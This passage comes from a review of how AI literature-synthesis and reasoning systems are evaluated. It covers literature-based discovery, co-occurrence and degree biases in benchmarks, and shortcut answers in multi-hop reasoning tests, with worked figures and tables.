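To test the controls, Deng and colleagues compared versions of the method on 3,000 questions. With all the controls in place, the agent solved 64.2% of the questions, averaging 92 searches per solved question. With six controls removed, it solved 92.0% with an average of 31 searches. Removing only the blurring of names and values raised the success rate to 78.8%, the largest effect among the three controls they tested separately.

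Harder questions can also be less clear. Three annotators examined 50 questions before and after the software revised them to remove shortcuts. The share with only one possible answer fell from 96% to 92%, and the share with unambiguous wording fell from 98% to 92%. These drops amount to two and three questions, so they could be due to chance.

Deng and colleagues also found that a long search doesn't always mean the answer was hard to find. On questions from OpenSeeker, another dataset, the agent made about 50 searches per solved question, but the answer first appeared after an average of 2.5 rounds. Much of the later work may have been checking or detours.

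This weakens Jung and colleagues' argument that the systems' longer answer times in the clean room are a sign of real synthesis. Tool calls by o3 deep research rose from 11.4 to 14.9 per question, but the agent could have used the extra calls to look for the page that the filter had hidden. It would be more informative to record when the review's conclusion first appears in the material that the agent retrieves.

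Some of these remedies would not work for medical questions. If a test replaced "aspirin" with "a common painkiller", trials of other drugs would become eligible and the right conclusion might change. Combining facts is more promising. A test could ask about a group of trials that no published review has pooled, such as only those in women over 60. Its makers could calculate the accepted answer from the trial data, and a system that found the existing review would still have to select the trials and work out the result.

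## Predicting discoveries from terms that appear together

Literature-based discovery is the search for connections that nobody has made yet, so no published review can reveal them. A system combines facts from separate papers and proposes a link that none of the papers reports. Many systems find these facts by counting which terms appear together, and many of the tests also count terms that appear together.

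### Fish oil and Raynaud's

The field began in 1986, when the information scientist Don Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. *EpiphaNet* (Cohen, Whitfield and colleagues, 2010) describes his steps. Swanson found a few reports that patients with Raynaud's had more viscous blood and stiffer red blood cells. He then searched for articles on these properties that didn't mention Raynaud's in their titles, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.

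A (Raynaud's) is linked to B (blood viscosity), and B to C (fish oil), so A may be linked to C. Open discovery means starting from A and looking for any promising C. Closed discovery means starting from a suspected link between A and C and looking for a B that would explain it.

Wren (2004) reports in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* that a double-blind trial supported the idea in 1989. A later study found no significant effect on Raynaud's in patients with a related blood disorder.

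Swanson's argument depended on direction, because Raynaud's is associated with higher blood viscosity and fish oil lowers it. A food that raised blood viscosity would have the same A–B–C link to Raynaud's but might make the disease worse. A system that records only which terms appear together can't distinguish between the two foods.

### A score for co-occurring terms

Some terms appear together only because both are common. Wren's score, based on a standard measure called mutual information, corrects for this by comparing how often two terms share an abstract with how often they would do so by chance:

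$$M(A,B)=\frac{P(AB)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

Here *P*(*A*) and *P*(*B*) are the shares of abstracts that contain each term, and *P*(*AB*) is the share that contain both. The usual version takes the logarithm of this ratio, so independent terms score 0. Wren leaves out the logarithm, so independent terms score 1 and pairs that rarely appear together score close to 0 instead of below 0.

The table gives invented counts for a collection of 100,000 abstracts.

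| Abstracts with A | Abstracts with B | Both, expected by chance | Both, observed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.00004 | 1 | 25,000 |

The last row shows a weakness of the score. Two rare terms that appear together in a single abstract get a very high score, even if the abstract reports that they are unrelated. Common terms can't score high, however important the connection. The word "blood" appeared in 17.5% of the records Wren analysed, so no term's score with "blood" could be much above 1/0.175, or about 5.7.

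Wren scores a possible link between A and C by taking the lower of the A–B and B–C scores for each shared term B, then averaging these lower scores. He uses the lower score because an inference from A to C through B is only as strong as the weaker of the two links. The possible links have to be ranked because nearly every term is connected to nearly every other through some B. Wren's network, built from 12.9 million records, had 112,805 terms and almost 10.9 million direct links.

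Fish oil ranked 1,512th in the list for Raynaud's, and magnesium, which Swanson had proposed for migraine, ranked 458th in the list for migraine. Simply counting the shared B terms ranked them higher, at 1,025th and 166th. Wren doesn't accept these ranks as a fair test, partly because few researchers had followed up the link between fish oil and Raynaud's. Only five papers mentioned both, and three of those were about text mining.

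In Wren's own comparison, the new score did far better than counting (43% against 9%). But the comparison measured how early each method listed known links with high mutual information, which favoured the new score because it uses mutual information to make its list.

### Testing by date

In the oldest kind of test, a system must rediscover a known link, such as the one between fish oil and Raynaud's, from papers published before the discovery. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* found that this was by far the most common test. The test relies on a handful of cases that developers know in advance. *Avoiding background knowledge* notes that a system can look excellent by suggesting a very large number of connections, most of them not worth pursuing.

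Testing by date, or time slicing, provides many more cases. The developers choose a cutoff year, give the system only older papers, and compare its predictions with the pairs of terms that first appear together after the cutoff. *The effect of word sense disambiguation accuracy on literature based discovery* describes a test with a cutoff at the end of 2005. It counted as new knowledge all 2,320,301 pairs of concepts that first shared a title after that date.

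Few of these pairs can be discoveries. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, points out that Ebolavirus and professional burnout appear together in Medline, a database of biomedical papers, as do Alzheimer's disease and "elderly". A system gets credit for predicting either pair.

Suppose that 1,000 new pairs appear after the cutoff and 20 of them are real discoveries. Two invented systems each predict 200 pairs:

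| System | Predictions that later co-occur | Real discoveries among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Y | 30 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

X scores more than three times as high as Y, although Y found 15 of the discoveries and X found two. X could score this high by pairing common terms that happened not to have appeared together yet.

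The test can also penalize correct predictions. *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery* notes that the test can't distinguish a wrong prediction from a new one.

One improvement is to count relations instead of shared appearances. A program called SemRep extracts statements such as "drug treats disease" from sentences. *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* used it to build a set of 1,193,495 new pairs from 2006 to 2015. Fewer of these pairs should be accidental, but software can misread a sentence, and a published relation may still be trivial. For *LION LBD*, researchers took the slower approach of searching cancer journals for discoveries that fit a causal chain from A through B to C, and chose 50 candidates.

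In *Hakken*, Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026) describe a newer system, developed at Sony AI, that predicts the type of relation as well as whether one exists. The main test used relations first published after 2020, and counted a prediction as wrong if nobody had published it by the end of the test period. Besold and colleagues also tested three predictions in the laboratory and confirmed two, one of which was an interaction between the genes TP53 and BAMBI. A test based on publication dates, run before those experiments, would have counted both correct predictions as errors. Three predictions, chosen after biologists had reviewed batches of the system's output, are too few to estimate how many of its 1.5 million hypotheses about ageing are true.

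### Moreau's proposals

Moreau argues that the field is "built on sand" because it has never settled what counts as a discovery. Another researcher checked three published discoveries and found that none of them was one, even though the original paper had discussed each in detail. An automatic test can hardly get such cases right if experts can't agree on them.

In the short term, Moreau wants journals to require testing by date, which at least uses many cases and counts missed discoveries as well as false ones. In the longer term, researchers should build large sets of discoveries that experts have labelled. Biologists and social scientists may mean different things by "discovery", so several sets for different fields are more realistic than one. Where annotators disagree, the share who call something a discovery could serve as its label.

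Labelling is expensive and brings little prestige, so Moreau also proposes shared competitions and editorial policies that welcome papers on evaluation, even imperfect ones.

Moreau gives examples of meaningless pairs but doesn't estimate how common they are. The case against date tests would be stronger if experts had labeled a few hundred randomly chosen new pairs as real discoveries or meaningless. It would also help to know whether systems rank in the same order when only the real discoveries count. If they did, the meaningless pairs would lower every system's score without changing which system ranks best.

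### Calling every pair related

A similar problem affects relation extraction, where the two terms already appear together and the system has to decide whether the text relates them. The simplest procedure is to answer yes every time. This all-positive baseline finds every real relation among the test pairs, so its recall is 1. Its precision, *p*, is the share of pairs that the test's makers count as related. F1 is then:

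$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot p\cdot 1}{p+1}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

If 90% of the pairs are related, the baseline scores 0.95 without reading anything.

Two studies report a co-occurrence baseline alongside trained models. In *A Silver Standard Corpus of Human Phenotype-Gene Relations*, Sousa, Lamurias and Couto (2019) collected sentences that name both a gene and a human abnormality, such as hearing loss, and counted a pair as related if an existing database file of such relations listed it. In *Learning Informative Representations of Biomedical Relations with Latent Variable Models*, Shah and Fauqueur (2020) used pairs of genes, diseases and chemicals that appeared together in at least one sentence.

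| Study | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sousa and colleagues | Call every pair related | 0.350 | 1.000 | 0.519 |
| Sousa and colleagues | BO-LSTM, a trained network | 0.692 | 0.420 | 0.523 |
| Sousa and colleagues | BioBERT, a biomedical language model | 0.790 | 0.584 | 0.672 |
| Shah and Fauqueur | Call every pair related | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.060 |
| Shah and Fauqueur | Attention model | 0.111 | 0.270 | 0.157 |
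| Shah and Fauqueur | Their own model | 0.125 | 0.259 | 0.169 |

BO-LSTM's F1 score is barely higher than that of a baseline that ignores the text, because the network misses more than half of the real relations. But about 69% of the pairs it lists are right, compared with 35% for the baseline, so a biologist who can check only a few pairs would much prefer its list.

The baseline uses the same procedure in both studies and involves no reading of the text. Its F1 is almost nine times as high in one study as in the other only because the share of related pairs differs. An F1 of 0.5 would therefore be far above the baseline on Shah and Fauqueur's data but below it on the gene–phenotype data.

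The labels are uncertain too. In the gene–phenotype test, the file listed 77 of the 220 pairs, which gives the baseline its precision of 0.35. Curators who read the sentences found a relation in 153, by the paper's way of counting. If their judgements were correct, the baseline's precision would be about 0.70 and its F1 0.82. Sousa and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to software that recognised the abnormalities badly, so the true share of related pairs may be lower. Shah and Fauqueur likewise treated a pair as unrelated if it was missing from several databases, but it may be missing only because nobody had recorded the relation.

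### Why well-studied items are good guesses

A system that says yes to popular terms can do better than one that says yes to everything. In a network of scientific terms, a heavily studied gene or drug has many links, and the number of links is called its degree. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues showed in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (2024) how the usual way of testing predictions rewards favoring high-degree terms. They studied networks in general, but researchers use the same kind of test for drugs and diseases.

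The test hides some of a network's links and mixes them with pairs that have no link. A method must score the hidden links higher. Suppose aspirin has 100 links and an obscure compound has one. A hidden link drawn at random is 100 times as likely to involve aspirin as the compound. The unlinked pairs are made from items drawn at random, so aspirin and the compound are about equally likely to appear in them. A pair that includes aspirin is therefore probably one of the hidden links.

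Aiyappa and colleagues measured how far this could go with a null model that uses nothing but degree:

$$s_{ij}=k_i\,k_j$$

The null model scores items *i* and *j* by multiplying their degrees, *k_i* and *k_j*. Success was measured by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a method scores a random real link above a random unlinked pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Across 90 networks, the null model averaged 0.83 and ranked 13th out of 26 methods, several of them neural networks.

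The advantage grows with inequality between the items. If the logarithm of the degree follows a normal curve with standard deviation *σ*, and popular items are no more likely than others to link to each other, their formula simplifies to:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi(\sigma)$$

Φ(*x*) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *x*. If all items have the same degree, *σ* is 0 and the null model scores 0.5. With a *σ* of 1 it scores 0.84, even though it uses no information about which items belong together.

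Aiyappa and colleagues corrected the test by drawing the unlinked pairs from a list in which each item appears once for every link it has. Aspirin would then be as common in the false pairs as in the real ones. The null model's score fell to 0.54, and it ranked last. The serious methods also changed order, with a graph convolutional network, a type of neural network for linked data, rising from 14th to second. The new ranking better matched how the methods performed on a more practical task, recommending links from the whole network. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026) repeated the correction on other networks, where the score of a baseline that uses only each item's number of links fell from 0.774 to 0.508.

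Whether to apply the correction depends on the goal. *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* (2025) includes the product of degrees among several simple scores for predicting new uses of drugs. A drug that treats ten diseases may be more likely than most to treat an eleventh. Researchers could reasonably use that information to choose what to test next, but they should remove it when testing whether a model understands the biology.

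### Forecasting the next trial

*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (Siu, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much language models add to predictions based on popularity. It asked six open models which drug targets, usually proteins that a drug acts on, would enter a first clinical trial for a given disease in the following year. Each target that did enter a trial was presented with ten others that developers had already tried against related diseases but not this one.

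The baseline, which counts the related diseases for which developers have tried a target, had an AUC of 0.754. The models did no better overall. With no papers or database to consult, they scored between 0.719 and 0.768 on trials that began after their training data ended. These scores were almost as high as those for earlier trials, so the models probably weren't recalling the trials.

Siu and colleagues then added evidence from a database of biomedical relations, restricted to what was known before each decision. The scores for the later trials hardly changed. When they used the newest version of the database instead, the scores rose to between 0.800 and 0.943, because the evidence usually included a record of the trial that the models had to predict. A system can therefore appear to forecast discoveries when it is reading about them, much as the search agents in SciConBench could find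 the published review.

Siu and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and didn't let them reason before answering, so stronger models may beat the count. But even a perfect score would only show that a model can predict what researchers will try next, not what will work. Researchers decide which proteins get a first trial, and they tend to concentrate on ones that others have already studied.

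### Genes with long records

Popularity also affects diagnosis. Neeley, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*, gave models the symptoms of patients with rare genetic diseases and lists of 5, 25 or 50 candidate genes. Doctors had already identified the gene responsible for each patient's disease. GPT-4 did best, and in one group of patients it put the right gene first about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

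The models tended to rank a gene higher if ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants and their effects, had more submissions about it. Neeley and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards genes that appear often in the literature and in the models' training text. That is plausible, but a gene may also have many submissions because it causes disease often and with recognisable symptoms, which would make its cases easier for anyone to solve. A test could separate these explanations by comparing little-studied and well-studied genes that match the symptoms equally well.

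Testing on solved cases makes the bias toward well-documented genes look harmless. In these cases, someone has already connected the gene to the patient's disease, so preferring well-documented genes will often help. But many families who still have no diagnosis may have a causal gene with little documentation, and the same preference would rank that gene lower.

Models also ranked genes lower when they came later in the prompt. To address this and the literature bias, Neeley and colleagues split the candidates into random groups of five, had GPT-3.5 estimate each gene's probability within its group, and averaged the results over repeated draws. This raised accuracy, especially for long lists. Reshuffling should reduce the effect of position, but it doesn't change how well known a gene is. The claim that literature bias fell rests on the higher accuracy rather than on a weaker link with ClinVar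 counts.

All the models in the study date from 2023 and 2024. The correlation may be weaker in current models, though they too learn from a literature that covers some genes far more than others.

### Co-occurrence as a first filter

These faults matter most when co-occurrence is the final answer. As a way to decide what to read, co-occurrence has advantages. Wren calls it simple and comprehensive, and it needs no trained model or list of relation types. A researcher can use it to screen thousands of drugs against a disease, which would be impractical by hand, and then examine only the pairs that appear together more often than chance would predict.

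Someone must check 1/*p* pairs for each real relation, which is about three for the gene–phenotype sentences and about 32 for Shah and Fauqueur's pairs. A person can manage three, but having to check 32 is a strong reason to automate the next step. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) lists the need for extensive manual work among the field's unsolved problems.

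Both studies included only pairs that appeared in the same sentence, so they left out relations described across two sentences or with an unfamiliar synonym. The baseline's perfect recall therefore doesn't prove that the filter finds every relation.

Freeman, Millikin and colleagues (2025), in *SKiM-GPT*, combine the filter with a language model that reads the abstracts. Their system works in three steps:

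1. It searches PubMed for A–B and B–C pairs that share abstracts significantly more often than chance.
2. A small language model removes abstracts that aren't relevant to the user's hypothesis, such as "this drug treats breast cancer through its effect on this gene".
3. A larger model reads the remaining abstracts and scores the hypothesis from −2 (strongly refuted) to +2 (strongly supported), with an explanation.

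The second step is necessary partly because abbreviations are ambiguous. "AHR" is a gene but also stands for "adjusted hazard ratio", a statistic in many medical abstracts. On 72 test abstracts, the small model kept 46 of 48 relevant ones but also let through 8 of 24 irrelevant ones. Freeman and colleagues preferred this kind of error because the larger model can still ignore an irrelevant abstract but can't recover a missing one.

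The system's scores on 14 hypotheses about diseases, genes and drugs agreed closely with those of four experts (weighted kappa 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The experts were four of the paper's authors, and two had also chosen the hypotheses. Outside experts and a larger set of hypotheses would make the result more convincing.

A further test used the 20 strongest hits for breast cancer, 16 of which were correct. The system gave positive scores to all 16 and rejected three of the four incorrect hits. For the fourth, it found no relevant abstracts, because the gene name SLN is also short for "sentinel lymph node". Calling every hit correct would have given 80% accuracy. The language model raised this to 95%, a difference of three hits. The strongest hits are also the easiest, since many pair well-known cancer drugs with the genes they act on. The model's judgement should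 matter much more for weaker hits, where accidental pairs are more common.

Freeman and colleagues also checked whether the model was judging from memory. Without any abstracts, it gave approved breast cancer drugs strongly positive scores. When they supplied invented abstracts reporting that the drugs didn't help, the model strongly supported the hypothesis that they didn't. It was therefore following the text, as a literature-grounded system should. But it also accepted fabricated findings that contradicted a good deal of real evidence, so its score measures what the supplied abstracts claim, not how sound the studies are.

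Each expert took more than eight hours to read 159 abstracts, while the system took about 14 minutes and cost $8.62. At that price it could check far more hits than any laboratory could follow up, though it would still miss findings that appear only in the full text of a paper. Freeman and colleagues also warn that researchers publish fewer negative results than positive ones, which could skew the scores of hypotheses with only a few abstracts.

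## Answers learned from names that appear together in training text

Swanson connected Raynaud's syndrome to fish oil through blood viscosity before anyone had published the link. A multi-hop question has the same structure, but its answer is already known. It tests whether a model can combine two or more linked facts when the question leaves out the item that connects them. A model that has often read the first and last names together in its training text can answer without combining the facts.

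This shortcut depends on a particular pair of names appearing together in training text, unlike popularity bias in prediction tasks, which rewards common items in general. The same kind of association can pull a retriever towards the answer its model would predict, but here it lets a model answer without any documents.

### One question and two ways to answer it

Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. Johansson was born in 1984, and Los Angeles hosted the 1984 Games, so the answer is the United States. The year is the bridge, the item that connects the two facts. But Johansson is American, and many pages mention her together with the United States, so a model could answer correctly without knowing anything about the Olympics.

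Changing the person shows the difference:

| Person | Birth year | Host country | Answer from the person's nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlett Johansson | 1984 | United States | United States |
| Andrés Iniesta | 1984 | United States | Spain |
| Kim Kardashian | 1980 | Soviet Union | United States |

A model that relies on nationality gets only the first question right. A medical question can have the same weakness if it describes a disease and asks for a drug that papers constantly mention alongside the disease.

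Researchers usually study this with silent reasoning, in which the model must answer at once. The task is much easier if the model can write out its reasoning first, because it can name the year and then look up the host.

### Removing pairs that may have appeared together

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang et al., 2024) presents a test that leaves out questions like the one about Johansson. Yang and colleagues excluded a question if the name in it and the answer might have appeared together in training text. They couldn't see the training data, so they checked other text collections instead. They also removed questions that a model could guess because one answer was especially common.

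A model can fail a two-hop question simply because it doesn't know one of the facts. The relevant score, which Yang and colleagues call latent composability, therefore counts only questions where it knows both:

$$\text{composability}=\frac{\text{both single facts and the two-hop answer correct}}{\text{both single facts correct}}$$

The best models scored 80% on this measure when the bridge was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. A single average over all the questions would have hidden this difference. Models did far better when they could write out their reasoning, so the facts were available to them.

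An unfiltered test can make silent reasoning look much stronger than it is. Suppose a model knows both facts needed for each of 100 questions, and 40 of the questions involve names that often appear together in its training text. If it answers 36 of those 40 correctly but only 6 of the other 60, it scores 42% on the whole test and 10% after the 40 are filtered out. The actual difference depends on the questions and the model. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) interpret Yang and colleagues' work as showing that memorised answers explain most, though not all, of models' success at silent two-hop questions (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*).

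### Teaching models invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training text by making up the facts, so no earlier text could have linked the person in a question to the answer. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

For 450 of the 693 such chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models the task. The other 243 were for testing. The models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they answered without writing it out.

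Llama's accuracy rose above chance when both facts in a chain appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as successful silent reasoning, but they also suggest that the shared document made "Russ" directly predictive of "Showing". If so, the result demonstrates the co-occurrence shortcut.

Their stronger evidence comes from mixing invented and real facts. For example, they taught Llama that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts, Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without writing out its reasoning, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required combining the two, roughly a third of the 64% or so it would have answered if it had always combined the facts it knew.

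Balesni and colleagues state that shortcuts can't explain this result. Their claim is convincing for favourite programming languages, but less so for their example of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, born in Finland. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could guess the country without using the fact it had learned.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled all of a small model's training. They trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also included two-hop facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The table gives the smallest model's accuracy on two-hop questions left out of its final question-answering training.

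| Text added for the first group | People with added text | People with biographies only |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as structured records | 1% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Two-hop sentences that leave out the friend's name | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as records | 76% | 1% |

The model got 97% of the single facts in the first row right for both groups. Training on combined facts about some people never helped it combine facts about the others, so Karmim and colleagues suggest that it had learned associations for particular people rather than a general method. The second and third rows also suggest that appearing in the same text isn't always enough, because the added text helped only when it gave the answer and, like the question, didn't name the friend.

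Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained on text that combines facts before it can combine facts without writing out the steps. Llama's 20% seems to contradict this, since its fictional people had never appeared in such text. But the real items that linked its facts, such as Scala, had appeared in much ordinary writing, whereas the friends in GPT-2's second group had appeared only in single-fact biographies. Earlier exposure to the linking item may therefore matter more than earlier exposure to the person the question is about.

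### Silent reasoning in newer models

The same model can both use shortcuts and actually combine facts. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found internal pathways for both. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes work that traced failures to "shortcut neurons", which link the first and last items directly.

Larger models have improved considerably at answering questions that require combining facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions from facts that nobody would normally mention together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt also chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

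GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. Two newer models did better, especially when the question was followed by filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler adds no information but gives the model more computation before it answers.

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
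| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The bridges in these questions are mostly numbers, much like the years that earlier models had failed on, so Gemini's 60% looks like real progress. The figure is somewhat uncertain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns written reasoning off. Greenblatt rejected any response with visible reasoning and estimated a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the result. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

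Open models trained on less text still do poorly on silent two-hop questions. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of public text correctly answered only about half of a set of these questions about birth years, and most of the smaller models were close to guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the larger models' advantage.

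### Medical questions without the commonest concepts

Many medical tests require little multi-step reasoning. *Reasoning or Knowledge*, by Thapa, Wu and colleagues, used a trained classifier to sort the questions in 11 widely used biomedical benchmarks, and the classifier labeled only 32.8% of them as multi-step. *BioHopR* (2025) introduced two-hop questions for biomedicine, drawn from a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and the relations between them.

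Zi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Shortcut*, tried to remove shortcuts from such a graph before writing questions. They worry about hubs, concepts such as "blood" or "inflammation" that connect to almost everything. Diabetes affects the blood and blood supplies the bones, so a graph can link diabetes to fractures in two steps without explaining the connection. Their benchmark, ShatterMed-QA, has 10,558 questions in English and Chinese, including 2,019 in the hard group.

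The software builds the questions as follows:

1. It divides medical texts where the topic changes, groups and summarises the pieces, and extracts relations between concepts.
2. It drops every concept that occurs more than 50 times, along with generic terms on a list, such as "patient" and "treatment".
3. It picks a chain of three concepts, A → bridge → B. One chain runs from diabetes through the build-up of sugar-damaged proteins to the cells that make bone.
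4. A language model writes a case about a patient with A and asks about B, without naming the bridge.
5. For a wrong option, the software takes a concept closely related to the bridge and follows it to its own effect. In the diabetes example, this is damage to the cells around nerves, which is also a real complication of diabetes.

Removing hubs either lengthens the shortest route between two concepts or leaves it unchanged, provided a route remains. Zi and colleagues give an example in which the route grows from two steps to four, but the average shortest route lengthened by only 1% to 2%, from 3.549 to 3.603 steps in the Chinese graph and from 2.772 to 2.802 in the English one.

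Deleting "blood" from the graph changes which questions the software writes, but not what a model has already learned from its training text. Zi and colleagues didn't check how often a question's first concept and its answer appear together in print, so a model may still have learned the pair directly.

The table shows accuracy for six of the 21 models, without any documents.

| Model | English, easy | English, hard | Chinese, easy | Chinese, hard |
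|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 96.8% | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 96.3% | 93.9% | 92.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 86.5% | 95.1% | 92.4% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 77.2% | 55.8% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | 80.6% | 64.7% | 92.3% | 73.1% |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 60.6% | 54.6% | 52.2% | 44.0% |

Several small models scored much lower on the hard questions than on the easy ones, but GPT-5-mini dropped by less than two points in either language. Zi and colleagues attribute the drops to the removal of hubs. Comparing easy and hard questions doesn't test that explanation, because both sets come from the graph with the hubs removed. A test would require questions from the same texts with the hubs left in.

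The paper's abstract reports that leading models fall into the designed traps at rates of up to 53%, which is a share of their errors, not of all questions. GPT-5-mini made 66 errors on the hard questions and chose the related wrong option in 35 of them, or 1.7% of the 2,019 questions. With four options per question, a model choosing wrong answers at random would choose that option a third of the time, so GPT-5-mini did favour it. But a doctor who was unsure would probably also choose the most plausible wrong answer. BioMistral, the weakest model, chose the related wrong option in only 26% of its errors.

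One case shows that a model can find the bridge and still make such an error. A young man has had a productive cough all his life, and his heart is on the right side of his chest. The question asks which bacterium most often causes pneumonia after a viral infection. The bridge is Kartagener syndrome, in which the tiny hairs that clear the airways don't work. GPT-5-mini named the syndrome correctly but got the second fact wrong, choosing *Staphylococcus aureus* instead of *Streptococcus pneumoniae*.

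A better example of a surface cue is the case of a woman with fibroids who receives a drug that gives "continuous stimulation" to the cells releasing two hormones. After eight weeks both hormones are low, because the cells have stopped responding. Gemma-2-9b and BioMistral answered that both would be high, apparently because of the word "stimulation".

### Restoring the missing evidence

Zi and colleagues then gave each model the questions it had got wrong, this time with the source paragraph among other retrieved texts. GPT-5-mini corrected 67% of its errors, GPT-4.1-mini 70% and BioMistral 61%. Meditron corrected only 7%, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it may have had trouble with the longer prompt.

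Zi and colleagues conclude that the models lacked knowledge and could reason well enough once they had it. In the Kartagener case, however, the supplied text stated that *Streptococcus pneumoniae* is the most common cause, so a model could copy the answer without combining facts. Supplying only the linking fact, such as the name of the syndrome, would be a better test. The recovery rate also excludes questions that a model answered correctly without the extra text but incorrectly with it, so the overall gain is unknown.

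Some of the accepted answers are doubtful too. Three physicians reviewed the 327 hard questions in Chinese and judged 21 incorrect, 9 in conflict with newer guidelines and 33 ambiguous. GPT-5-mini differed from the accepted answer on only 12 of the 327, so it gave the accepted answer to at least nine of the 21 incorrect questions. Its high score may therefore partly reflect an ability to predict the expected answer to a textbook question.

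### When the disease hardly affects the answer

A model can also ignore the first name in a question and answer from the wording around it. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021) found this in *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, using BioLAMA, a test of 49,000 single biomedical facts. Models filled the blank in sentences such as "Hepatitis has symptoms such as [blank]". Sung and colleagues had removed facts whose answer was part of the question, such as iron for iron deficiency.

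The best model, Bio-LM, put a correct answer first for 7.3% of the facts and in its top five for 18.5%. On two of the three data sources, always giving the most common answer for each relation would have been correct more often than Bio-LM's first choice.

When asked which protein a chemical makes more active, Bio-LM gave ESR1 as its first answer for all four chemicals tested: two pesticides, a laboratory reagent and a dye. Its top five answers included a correct one for two of the four. But it suggested quite different drugs for influenza and tremor, so the disease did affect its answers for some relations.

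To measure this, Sung and colleagues hid the name and recorded the probability the model gave each answer. They compared these probabilities with how often the model ranked each answer first when the names were visible. For example, a model might give "pain" a probability of 30% when no disease is named, and rank it first for 20 of 100 diseases. They call the correlation between the two sets of figures "prompt bias", and it was over 0.6 for all the language models.

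A high correlation isn't always a fault, because pain is a symptom of many diseases. A fairer measure would also compare the predictions with how often each answer is correct. Sung and colleagues, however, found a lower correlation for a search tool that looked up the same facts in PubMed. The language models date from before 2021 and are far weaker than current ones.

When Sung and colleagues replaced disease names with synonyms, BERT's accuracy changed the least. BERT also had the highest prompt bias, so its accuracy was probably stable because its answers depended little on the disease name.

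### Estimating what a model has read

Whether a model used a shortcut depends on its training text, which developers seldom release. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the cause of these failures can't be diagnosed in proprietary models. Researchers who want to filter questions by co-occurrence therefore have to search a substitute, such as a public collection of web pages.

Suppose the substitute contains a share *c* of the model's training documents, and a pair of names appears together in *n* of those documents. If the missing documents are a random selection, the chance that the search finds none of the *n* is:

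$$P(\text{pair missed})=(1-c)^n$$

With *c* at 0.8, the search misses 20% of pairs that appear together once, but only about 0.03% of pairs that appear together five times. It would find most of the pairs a model is likely to have learned well. But the missing documents may not be random. If a developer licensed a set of medical textbooks that aren't on the public web, the search could miss even pairs that appear together in every one of them.

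A search for pages that contain both names can miss pages that use a synonym or are written in another language, and a model may have learned the pair from those. The search can also flag pairs the model hasn't learned, since a model doesn't necessarily learn every pair that shares a page. Removing all the flagged pairs from a test leaves questions about more obscure connections, which may be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

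Using invented facts and models trained on known text avoids these problems, but models may not learn a few hundred invented facts in the way they learn facts repeated across the web. One compromise is to search the training text of an open model trained on a public corpus, then compare the model's accuracy on pairs of names that do and don't appear together in that text. This would measure the shortcut in the open model, but applying the result to a proprietary model would require assuming that the two were trained on similar text.

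## Whether a shortcut is a failure of reasoning

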